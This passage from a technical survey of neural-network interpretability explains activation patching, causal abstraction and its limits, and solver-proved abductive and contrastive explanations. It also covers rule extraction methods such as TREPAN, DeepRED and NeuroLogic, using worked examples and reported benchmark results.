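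PCI picked the right thrower for more than 85% of bottles with up to about 60 variables, according to the paper's overview, or up to 73 to 89 variables, according to its appendix. At one setting, its average accuracy was 94% with variables held fixed and 86% without. The task was fairly easy, since guessing would be right half the time and each bottle could be judged separately. Exhaustive search is also a weak baseline, so the test doesn't show whether PCI is faster than a well-designed search for actual causes.

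PCI loses its main advantage in the two-level model of a classifier with independent features, because the model has no variables between the features and the output to hold fixed. A real network has many units in between, which someone with white-box access can hold fixed or replace.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies the activity of part of a network from one run into another. Most recent work applies it to language models, which predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, traces the idea to Vig and colleagues, who in 2020 followed gender bias through the layers of a transformer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses it to study a model that switches from English to French after a certain sequence of words. The procedure needs three runs:

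1. The clean run uses the text with the trigger. The model continues in French, and the researchers save the activations of all the components they want to study.
2. The corrupt run replaces the model's representation of the trigger with random noise. The model continues in English.
3. The patched run repeats the corrupt run, but replaces the activation of one component with the saved one.

If the patched run moves the output back towards French, the component carries information about the trigger that the rest of the network can use. The researchers report the effect as the percentage of the original behaviour that returns. They also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupt activation into the clean run.

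The two directions correspond to the two kinds of masking explanation. Restoring one component in a corrupt run tests whether that component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, as when ReX reveals a few pixels of a masked image. Corrupting one component in a clean run tests whether that component is necessary for the behaviour. Both results depend on the chosen pair of texts, as a masking explanation depends on the masking value.

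Patching requires a separate run for each component. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate all the effects quickly, then check the most promising components with real patches. The book also says that patching allows "definitive causal claims". That is true for the specific replacement and texts tested, but a claim about what the component does in general goes beyond that evidence.

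*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to study how the Qwen3 language models continue a rhyming poem. In one example, the first line ends "The children laughed in bliss". When the researchers patched in activations from the same line with "joy" in place of "bliss", the model continued "until they all became a toy". Patching at the last word had little effect in the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The peak effect was 0.48 in the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.74 in the one with 32 billion. Patching at the line break had no clear effect in any of the models.

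These results suggest that the larger models get the rhyme from the last word when they need it, rather than storing it at the line break. The evidence is weak because it comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the margins of error are wide. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the 95% interval is 0.25 to 0.72.

A patch can also change the output merely by disturbing the network. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) has unusually careful controls for this. The researchers patched Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B on 512 questions, after choosing the layers and positions on 128 questions from a different collection. They compared each patch with a random change of the same size and with a patch that replaced an activation with itself, which should do nothing. They counted an effect as confirmed only if patches in both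 directions shifted the answer as expected and the 95% intervals excluded zero.

### Testing a logical description against the network

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about the computation. Researchers write down a simple algorithm, match its intermediate variables to parts of the network, and check whether replacing a variable's value in the algorithm has the same effect as replacing the activations in the matching part of the network.

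For the applicant network, we could describe the rule as

- Work record = experience or reference
- Accept = degree and work record

This description agrees with all eight rows of the table, but a network can produce the table without ever computing the work record. Consider two networks with a hidden layer:

- Network A has three hidden units. One copies the degree, the second is experience + reference, and the third is experience + reference − 1, with negative values replaced by zero. The network accepts if the first unit plus the second minus the third is at least 2.
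- Network B has one hidden unit, 2 × degree + experience + reference − 2, again with negative values replaced by zero. The network accepts if this unit is at least 1.

The test runs the network on one input, the base, and takes the replacement from another, the source. For example, the base can be (1,0,0), a degree alone, and the source (0,1,0), experience alone. The network rejects both. In the algorithm, replacing the base's work record with the source's gives a degree and a work record, so the answer changes to "accept".

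In network A, copying the second and third units from the source gives 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the network accepts, as the description does. The two agree for all 64 pairs of base and source, so network A implements the description. In network B, the hidden unit is 0 for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing and the network still rejects.

The two networks satisfy the same logical statements about inputs and outputs, and only an intervention on the hidden units distinguishes them. The logical rule describes which inputs lead to acceptance, and the swap is a causal test of whether the network reaches its answer through the steps in that rule.

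The standard measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. Large networks have too many pairs to test all of them. High accuracy therefore supports the match only on the tested pairs and doesn't establish an exact abstraction, as *PLOT* (2026) notes.

Network A also shows why researchers often can't match a variable to a single unit. The work record is the second unit minus the third, so copying only one of them can give the wrong answer. Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two inputs, then reverses the rotation and finishes the run. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

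Researchers have applied these tests to current and older language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses distributed alignment search on Llama and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic concepts, which wrap around like the months of the year. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swapped activations at the position where Pythia models predict the next word. At the best layer, models with at least 160 million parameters gave the source's answer in 92% to 98% of cases. The smallest model did so in only 28% of cases, but it was no more accurate without a swap. This experiment was a check that the method could detect an effect, so it isn't evidence for a particular algorithm.

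### Can an alignment fit any algorithm?

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map between activations and variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, almost any algorithm matches almost any network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
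- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input. The third assumption guarantees that some activations will produce the answer the algorithm needs. The map can then perform the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. Network B doesn't meet the second assumption, because its hidden unit is 0 for five of the eight applicants.

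The experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. Using a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned it with trained models that were too small to solve the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of numbers, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

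One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the name task, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, so its success depended on what the network had learned. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps for this reason. However, the test can then miss anything a network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks use non-linear representations, but that nobody had found a causal variable represented this way in a pretrained large language model.

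Another reply is that the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn the map used in its proof from limited data, or that the map would work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe this map as an extreme form of overfitting, since it requires perfect information about the network and its activations. A map that works on very different inputs would therefore be better evidence. But the experiments measured accuracy on pairs that were not used for training, so a simple held-out test is not enough to rule out a misleading map.

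Comparing networks at different stages of training also helps. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the name task, simpler maps became enough for a perfect match. We can therefore learn something from how simple the map can be that we can't learn from accuracy alone. Researchers still have no agreed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and earlier researchers faced the same problem when they trained small classifiers to read information out of a network's activations.

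Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add a unit that records the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the network, so it can't affect the output. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

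For example, suppose the gender unit is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. A separate number direction in the activations does control the verb, and is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The map treats the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable. Copying this variable's value from a sentence about one woman into a sentence about one man raises both coordinates by 1. The number coordinate goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model outputs "are". The two sentences differ only in gender, and the verb changes because the map combines the gender unit with the number direction.

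Testing other sentence pairs would show that the algorithm in this example is false. A swap between two sentences about women changes neither coordinate, so the model still writes "is", while the false algorithm predicts "are". Real cases may be harder to spot. Sutter and colleagues (2026) report that distributed alignment search with linear maps found such features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network.

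The paper also recounts an earlier form of the dispute, in which Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that an intervention can work through directions the network doesn't normally use, giving a false impression of its mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not a problem in itself. The new examples are harder to dismiss this way because the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb.

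## Abductive and contrastive explanations proved by a solver

Logic-based explanations concern only a network's inputs and outputs, unlike interventions inside the network, which test how it reaches its answers. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can be changed to get a different output while the others stay fixed. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) describes abductive explanations as answering "why?" and contrastive explanations as answering "why not?".

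Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, defines both through conditions on a set of features S. If x is the input to explain and f is the network, the conditions are:

- S forces the output: for all inputs z, if z agrees with x on every feature in S, then f(z) = f(x).
- S can change the output: for some input z, z agrees with x on every feature outside S, and f(z) ≠ f(x).

An abductive explanation is a minimal set that meets the first condition, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set that meets the second. A contrastive explanation in this sense allows the prediction to change to any other class, whereas Miller's contrastive causes concern one particular alternative.

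This table checks both conditions for the accepted applicant (1,1,1), with an input that settles the question where one is enough:

| Set | Does fixing it force acceptance? | Can changing only this set lead to rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No: (0,0,0) | No |
| {degree} | No: (1,0,0) | Yes: (0,1,1) |
| {experience} | No: (0,1,0) | No |
| {reference} | No: (0,0,1) | No |
| {degree, experience} | Yes | Yes: (0,0,1) |
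| {degree, reference} | Yes | Yes: (0,1,0) |
| {experience, reference} | No: (0,1,1) | Yes: (1,0,0) |
| All three | Yes | Yes: (0,0,0) |

Her abductive explanations are {degree, experience} and {degree, reference}. Her contrastive explanations, {degree} and {experience, reference}, are also the actual causes of her acceptance.

### How each kind determines the other

A hitting set for a family of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The applicant's two contrastive explanations are {degree} and {experience, reference}. A set that hits both must contain the degree and either experience or the reference, so the minimal hitting sets are {degree, experience} and {degree, reference}, which are her two abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations are the two contrastive ones.

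Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this works for every classifier. The argument has two steps:

1. Suppose S misses some contrastive explanation C. Someone could then change C and get another class while every feature in S kept its value, so S doesn't force the output.
2. Suppose S doesn't force the output. Some input then agrees with x on S but gets another class. The features that differ all lie outside S, and they contain a contrastive explanation, which S misses.

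Fixing a set of features therefore forces the class exactly when the set hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. The minimal sets that do so are the abductive explanations. Similarly, changing a set of features can alter the class exactly when the set hits every abductive explanation, and the minimal sets that do so are the contrastive explanations. If a set misses an abductive explanation, changing the set leaves that explanation's features fixed, so the class stays the same. Conversely, if changing a set can't alter the class, the remaining features force the class, so they contain an abductive explanation that the set misses.

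A feature therefore belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. Marques-Silva calls all other features irrelevant and uses this definition to criticize Shapley values. In one example, a model with three features outputs 1/2 whenever the first feature is 1. For the input (1,1,2), only the first feature is relevant if any change in the output counts as a different prediction. Yet its Shapley value is 0, while those of the second and third features are −0.0625 and −0.25. These scores divide up the difference between 1/2 and the average output of 13/16 rather than measure relevance, but the example shows that a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still be important.

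### Deleting features one at a time

The standard algorithm finds one abductive explanation with a verifier, which is a solver for questions about networks:

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any permitted value.
3. Ask the verifier whether any input that agrees with the fixed features gets another class.
4. If so, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
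5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature.

For the applicant, freeing the degree allows (0,1,1), which the network rejects, so the degree stays fixed. Freeing experience can't change the decision while the degree and reference are fixed, so it stays free. Freeing the reference as well would allow (1,0,0), which the network also rejects, so the reference stays fixed. The algorithm returns {degree, reference}. If it had tried the reference before experience, it would have returned {degree, experience}.

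One pass is enough because freeing more features can only make it easier to change the class, so a feature that had to stay fixed early on must still be fixed at the end. ReX can't rely on one pass because it tests individual masked images, and revealing more of an image can change the class, as when the ladybug became a newt.

A similar pass finds a contrastive explanation. It starts with every feature free, tries fixing them one at a time, and leaves a feature free only if fixing it would make a change of class impossible. For the applicant, fixing the degree still allows rejection at (1,0,0). Fixing experience or reference as well would rule out rejection, so the explanation is {experience, reference}.

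The algorithm makes one solver query per feature, and each query can be hard to solve. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the work. One is to test the least important features first, which tends to give smaller explanations. The other is a binary search that tests groups of features together and needs roughly k × log₂(m) queries, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest explanation. For a 784-pixel image with explanations of at most 20 pixels, that is about 200 queries instead of 784. With explanations of 400 pixels, the search could take longer than testing each pixel separately.

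### Proving a class from bounds

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the verifier's task with a small network. The network takes three features between 0 and 1, passes them through three hidden units that replace negative values with zero, and outputs a score for each of two classes. The input (0,1,1) scores 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2.

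Suppose we free the first feature and fix the other two at 1:

1. The first hidden unit is 2 × first feature + 2 × second feature + third feature. It therefore lies between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.
2. The second hidden unit lies between 3 and 5, and the third between 6 and 7.
3. The score for class 1 is twice the first hidden unit plus the other two. It lies between 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 and 10 + 5 + 7 = 22.
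4. The same arithmetic gives a range of 46 to 55 for class 2.

Class 2 wins even if it gets its lowest score and class 1 gets its highest, so fixing the second and third features guarantees the prediction. If the second feature can vary too, class 1's score stays between 8 and 22 and class 2's between 37 and 55. These ranges don't overlap either, so fixing the third feature alone is enough.

If we also free the third feature, the score ranges are 0 to 22 for class 1 and 10 to 55 for class 2. These overlap, so this method can't free the third feature, and the paper calls it a minimal explanation. But the overlap doesn't prove that the class can change. Class 1 reaches 22 only when every feature is 1, and class 2 then scores 55. The numbers in the example imply that class 2 is at least 10 points ahead for every permitted input, so an exact verifier would free the third feature too and return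 the empty set.

Bounds can therefore prove that a set of features forces the class, but if the proof fails, the set may still force it. "Minimal" then means only that these bounds can't prove that another feature can be freed. Exact verifiers such as Marabou can determine whether a set forces the class, but they may have to consider two cases for each hidden unit, one where it is active and one where it outputs zero, so the number of combinations can double with each unit.

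### From prime implicants to VeriX

Marques-Silva traces this field to two teams working independently. In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche defined explanations as prime implicants, which are minimal combinations of values that make a yes/no formula true. This is why abductive explanations are also called prime-implicant explanations. They translate the classifier into a form that makes explanations easy to compute, but this works only for classifiers of limited size and complexity.

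In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva instead combined the deletion algorithm with a solver, which avoids the translation but scales poorly to larger neural networks. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026) still use their algorithm, removing features one at a time. *Slice and Explain* notes that bounds can speed up the solver.

VeriX, which Wu, Wu and Barrett published in 2023, applies the deletion algorithm to images with Marabou as its verifier. To make the task easier, it usually lets each free pixel change by at most a chosen amount ε, such as 1% of the full range. A counterexample is then an adversarial example that leaves the fixed pixels unchanged, so existing tools for testing robustness can search for one.

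The restriction weakens the guarantee considerably. If at most one entry on the applicant's form can change, the degree alone guarantees acceptance, because losing only experience or only the reference never leads to rejection. But the network rejects the applicant (1,0,0), who also has a degree. The guarantee doesn't cover her because her form differs from the original in two entries.

A pixel outside such an explanation may therefore still matter to the class. The proof shows that small changes to the free pixels can't alter the class, but it doesn't cover larger changes, such as painting them black. If the region contains no adversarial example, the explanation is empty, even though the network must have used something in the image to classify it.

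If free pixels can take any value, an explanation can include almost the whole image. When Kolárik and colleagues ran VeriX this way on three handwritten digits, it could free only a few isolated pixels. With changes limited to ε = 5%, it freed many more, but the permitted changes were barely visible.

### Proofs on smaller networks

Bassan and colleagues make each solver query easier by running it on a smaller network first. Their method merges hidden units that behave similarly and widens the output ranges to cover the error from merging. If a set of features forces the class in the smaller network, it also does so in the original.

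In the simplified example, the three merged hidden units share one range, which is 3 to 7 when the second and third features are fixed. The scores are then 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2. These don't overlap, so the proof still works. With only the third feature fixed, the scores are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the method splits some merged units and tries again. Merging only the first two units gives scores of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which are far enough apart for the proof to work.

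This technique is called abstraction-refinement. When a proof on the smaller network fails, the program runs the counterexample on the original network. If the original's predicted class changes too, the feature must stay fixed. If not, the program tries again with a larger version of the network. The first version has 10% of the hidden units, and each later version adds another 10%.

The team tested three networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The digit network has seven hidden layers of 200 units. The table compares the standard deletion algorithm with the new method. The last two columns give the average size of the explanation when the program stopped at a time limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 seconds, respectively:

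| Images | Standard: full time | New method: full time | Standard: pixels at limit | New method: pixels at limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 of 1,024 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |

Both methods return the same explanation if they run to the end, so the advantage is speed. Even so, explaining a traffic sign took almost three hours on average. The guarantees also cover only tiny changes, with ε = 0.01 for digits and signs and 0.001 for the photos.

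### Freeing many pixels at once

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees features in batches. It isn't safe to test each feature alone and then free all those that pass. The applicant, for example, can lose either experience or the reference and still be accepted, but she is rejected if she loses both.

The method calculates how much freeing each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival, and adds up these worst cases. In one example, the guaranteed leads over two rivals are 10 and 20 points. Freeing the first feature could reduce these leads by 2 and 8 points, the second by 7 and 4, and the third by 3 and 3. The program can free the first and third together because the total reductions are 5 and 11. Freeing the second as well would raise the first total to 12, more than the lead of 10, so that feature stays fixed. The program then recalculates the bounds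 with more precise assumptions and looks for another batch of features to free.

The table compares this method with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, on four small networks. The fully connected ones have 20 hidden units each.

| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time | FAME: size | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
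| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks. Its explanations were smaller on three, although the paper says they were consistently smaller. FAME's explanations may contain unnecessary features, while those from VeriX+ are minimal. FAME's can still be smaller because an input can have minimal explanations of very different sizes.

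The team also tried ResNet-2B, a network for CIFAR-10 photos with five convolutional and two fully connected layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only about 6 of 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, but took 32 minutes per photo on a powerful graphics processor. Holding the remaining 548 pixels fixed guarantees the class as long as the others change by at most 2/255, but nobody has shown that all 548 are needed. The paper also reports that the complete method freed 241 pixels on average, which is puzzling because its extra step can only free more.

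### Conditions that combine features

An abductive explanation either fixes a feature at one value or leaves it completely free. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) allows any condition that guarantees the class. Kolárik and colleagues' survey gives an example with three features, a, b and c, each between 0 and 4. The network calculates 2a + c and b − a − c, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses the first class if the first result is at least four times the second. For the input (1,1,3), these conditions all guarantee the first class:

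| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Abductive explanation | a = 1 and c = 3 |
| Interval explanation | a is at least 1 and c is at least 3 |
| Space explanation | a + c is at least 4 |

The last condition works because b is at most 4, so b − a − c can't be positive. This condition covers far more inputs than the others and shows that a high value of a can make up for a low value of c.

A technique called Craig interpolation produces such conditions. The solver first proves that "the input is (1,1,3)" contradicts "the network chooses another class". The program then extracts a weaker version of the first statement that still contradicts the second and involves only the features. This needs one proof instead of one per feature, but the proof becomes much harder as the network gets deeper.

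The newer method from Kolárik and colleagues addresses this problem by using the network's behaviour on the original input, where each hidden unit is either active or outputs zero. The method can require some or all of the units to stay in the same state, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states for those units. Because these requirements are added to the explanation, the guarantee still holds for the original network.

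The experiments used networks of up to 14 layers with 50 units per hidden layer, and allowed 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. The older version of space explanations never finished on networks with more than four layers. The new versions handled much deeper networks, though fixing every unit led to timeouts on some deep networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The new versions also outperformed VeriX on images, but VeriX was slightly faster on a heart-attack dataset with 13 features.

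Surprisingly, the added requirements didn't make the explanations narrower. In tests on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the explanations that fixed every unit covered all the inputs that those fixing none did. But these explanations can take up megabytes, so people need pictures or other summaries to understand them.

### Are proofs practical only for simple models?

Exact explanations are easy to compute for perceptrons, which are linear, and for monotonic classifiers, whose output never moves down the order of classes when a feature value rises. To check whether some features force the class of a monotonic classifier, we can set all the others to their lowest values and run it, then set them to their highest values and run it again. If both runs give the original class, so does every combination of values in between. Marques-Silva lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers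 among the other models for which finding one explanation is quick.

The experiments above show that the limit is less strict than that. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are generally neither linear nor monotonic. VeriX+ gives minimal explanations for small ReLU networks in seconds or minutes, and space explanations now work for some with more than ten layers. But VeriX+ and FAME consider only small changes to the input, FAME's sets may not be minimal, and space explanations can be too long to read.

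These networks are also very different from the ones people usually want to explain. ResNet-2B takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas ReX explains ResNet50 on images of 224 by 224 in seconds, though it doesn't prove anything about other inputs. The digit network in Bassan and colleagues' tests has more weights than ResNet-2B, but the difficulty of a proof also depends on the type of network, the size of the region and the precision of the bounds. Kolárik and colleagues found that more methods timed out with 200 units per layer, and they left convolutional networks for future work.

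### Large explanations, impossible inputs and hidden weights

Marques-Silva acknowledges that explanations with hundreds of pixels are hard for people to understand, and describes probabilistic explanations as one remedy. These require only that the class be likely enough when the free features vary at random. If every combination is equally likely, the applicant's degree gives a 75% chance of acceptance, so it would be enough to explain the decision at a threshold of 70% but not at 90%.

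The result depends on how the free features vary. For images, choosing each free pixel independently would fill the gaps with random noise, so we would learn little about real photos. The deletion algorithm is also no longer guaranteed to find a minimal explanation, because fixing another feature can lower the probability of the class.

A related objection is that an abductive explanation must hold for every combination of features, including impossible ones. An impossible combination can force an extra feature into the explanation. Suppose universities give every graduate a reference. The only possible applicants with degrees are then (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). The network accepts both, so the degree alone is an explanation if impossible applicants are excluded.

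Marques-Silva cites work that infers rules about which inputs can occur and includes them in the proof. This works well for forms with a few known rules, but a wrong rule could exclude real applicants. It is much less useful for photos, because nobody has a precise formula for a realistic photo. Security auditors may also want to keep strange inputs, since an attacker could use them.

The hardest objection is that the solver needs the network's weights, which a hospital renting a diagnostic network doesn't have. The hospital could train a simpler model to imitate the network and explain that model instead, but Boumazouza and colleagues point out that the guarantee may not hold for the original. The network's owner could compute the explanation, but the hospital would have to trust the result.

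Even when the weights are available, a proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Computers round numbers when they run a network, but Kolárik and colleagues use exact arithmetic in their proofs and note that including the rounding would make reliable proofs much harder.

Monotonic classifiers are an exception to the need for weights, because two runs of the classifier are enough to check each set of features. An exact explanation therefore requires only black-box access, provided the user already knows that the classifier is monotonic. Testing a sample of inputs can't establish monotonicity, since an untested pair of inputs could violate it.

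## Logical rules extracted from a whole network

An abductive explanation of the decision on one applicant also applies to other applicants. Since {degree, reference} explains why the network accepts (1,1,1), the network must accept everyone who has both. The goal of rule extraction is a short list of such rules that together describe a network's output for every input.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as

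φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

Here x is an input, N(x) is the network's output, φ is a condition on the input alone, and ψ is a condition on the output alone. The rule holds if every input that meets φ gives an output that meets ψ. An ideal set of rules has four properties:

- Correctness: whatever the rules predict is what the network outputs.
- Coverage: for every input, at least one rule determines the output.
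- Small size: there are few rules, and each is short.
- Cheap extraction: the algorithm that finds them is efficient.

For the applicant network, the rule "accept anyone who has a degree and either experience or a reference (or both), and reject everyone else" is correct, complete and short. The table's eight rows are also correct and complete, but they aren't a summary. "Reject anyone without a degree" is correct and very short, but it covers only half the rows.

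The conditions in a rule can take several forms. Propositional rules compare single features with fixed limits, as in "more than ten pages". Oblique rules compare a weighted sum of features with a limit, and M-of-N rules require at least M of N listed conditions to hold. The applicant network is an oblique rule, "accept if 2 × degree + experience + reference is at least 3". This is readable with three features. A weighted sum of 300 features would still be one rule, so it would meet the requirement for few rules, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the network.

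### Learning from the network's answers

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) divides extraction methods into three kinds, following a survey from 1995. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, so they need only black-box access. Decompositional methods use the units and weights inside the network, and eclectic methods combine the two.

TREPAN is a pedagogical method that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). It builds a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions, and each path through the tree is an if-then rule. The algorithm works as follows:

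1. Run the network on the training examples and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Start with a tree that has no questions and gives every input the same class.
3. Find the endpoint of the tree where another question could help most. This depends on how many inputs reach it and how often the tree disagrees with the network there.
4. Generate more inputs that would reach this endpoint and run the network on them, until there are at least 1,000 examples.
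5. Choose the yes/no question that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, leaving alone any endpoint where nearly all inputs seem to get the same class. Stop when the tree has 15 questions.

For the applicant network, a tree could first test whether the applicant has a degree and then whether they have at least one of experience and a reference.

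Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network give the same output. They also compared TREPAN's trees with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data:

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
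| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. These results are a good reason to extract rules from a network instead of learning them directly from the data, since the network can label as many new examples as the tree needs.

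### Working back through the layers

Zilke and colleagues' DeepRED is a decompositional method. Network A, from the section on interventions inside the network, shows how it works. Its first hidden unit is the degree and its second is experience + reference. Given all eight applicants as training examples, DeepRED could proceed like this:

1. Run the network on the training examples and record the activity of every unit.
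2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. Here, it could give the rule "accept if the first and second units are both above 0.5".
3. For each condition in these rules, learn a tree that predicts it from the layer below. The first unit is above 0.5 if the applicant has a degree. The second is above 0.5 if she has experience, or if she has a reference but no experience.
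4. Repeat step 3 until every condition is about the inputs. Network A has only one hidden layer, so this is already the case.
5. Substitute the conditions into each other and delete any that are contradictory or redundant. The result is "accept if degree and experience" and "accept if degree and reference but no experience".

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on a network that computes whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations for training, DeepRED extracted rules that reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. C4.5, trained on the network's outputs for the same combinations, did no better than chance, because no single input helps predict whether the number of 1s is odd.

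The rules for this network were correct but hardly comprehensible, with 128 clauses of 8 conditions each. About 46% of all DeepRED runs exceeded 24 hours or 10 gigabytes of memory, and only 4 of 21 succeeded on a network for handwritten digits. On another dataset, whose classes followed simple rules, C4.5 produced shorter rules with higher fidelity.

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids the long chain of substitutions. It builds classifiers from the hidden layers in parallel and combines them into one set of rules. Its running time grows only polynomially, and it produced fewer rules than earlier decompositional methods while using far less computation.

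### Logic programs and transformers

xDNN(ASP), which Trieu and Son (2026) describe in *xDNN(ASP)*, works back through the layers like DeepRED but keeps the intermediate rules. The result is a logic program in which "not A" holds if no rule establishes A. Their small example is a network with two yes/no inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The extracted program gives these reasons:

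- The output is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and otherwise 1.
- That unit is at most −0.372 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
- The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

The main test used 1,000 synthetic examples with ten features, only two of which affected the class. The best program was 94% accurate, compared with 96.3% for the network. When three features affected the class, the best program's accuracy fell to 83.4% and its network's to 91.9%.

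Trieu and Son calculate fidelity by comparing these accuracies rather than by checking whether the program and the network agree on each example. On the easier data, the program is wrong in 6% of cases and the network in 3.7%, so they agree on between 90.3% of cases, if their errors never overlap, and 97.7%, if their errors overlap as much as possible. For the harder task, the range is 75.3% to 91.5%. The two measures can give different results in practice, as with TREPAN's tree for promoters, which was only 3 percentage points less accurate than the network but disagreed with it on 14.3% of cases.

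The program grows in proportion to the network, so Trieu and Son concede that people may find it hard to read. It can still be useful for analysis. Counting how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules suggested that few of the 128 mattered, and a network with only 10 hidden units was just as accurate on the harder task.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a single layer instead of working layer by layer. It looks for units in that layer that are usually above some threshold for one class and below it for the others. A decision tree then combines conditions of the form "this unit is above its threshold" into rules. This table compares the method with three others on synthetic data like Trieu and Son's easier set, and on MAGIC, a dataset of simulated telescope signals. C5.0, the successor to C4.5, learns from inputs and outputs alone, and CGXPLAIN is a decompositional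 method from 2023.

| Method | Synthetic: fidelity | Synthetic: rules | MAGIC: fidelity | MAGIC: rules | MAGIC: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 53.0% | 1 | 85.4% | 58 | 2 s |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 87.4% | 392 | 240 s |
| CGXPLAIN | 92.4% | 4 | 91.5% | 7 | 45 s |
| NeuroLogic | 90.3% | 11 | 90.8% | 6 | 17 s |

NeuroLogic is much faster than the other two decompositional methods but has slightly lower fidelity. The paper says that NeuroLogic always gives the most concise rules, but CGXPLAIN needed fewer rules on the synthetic data.

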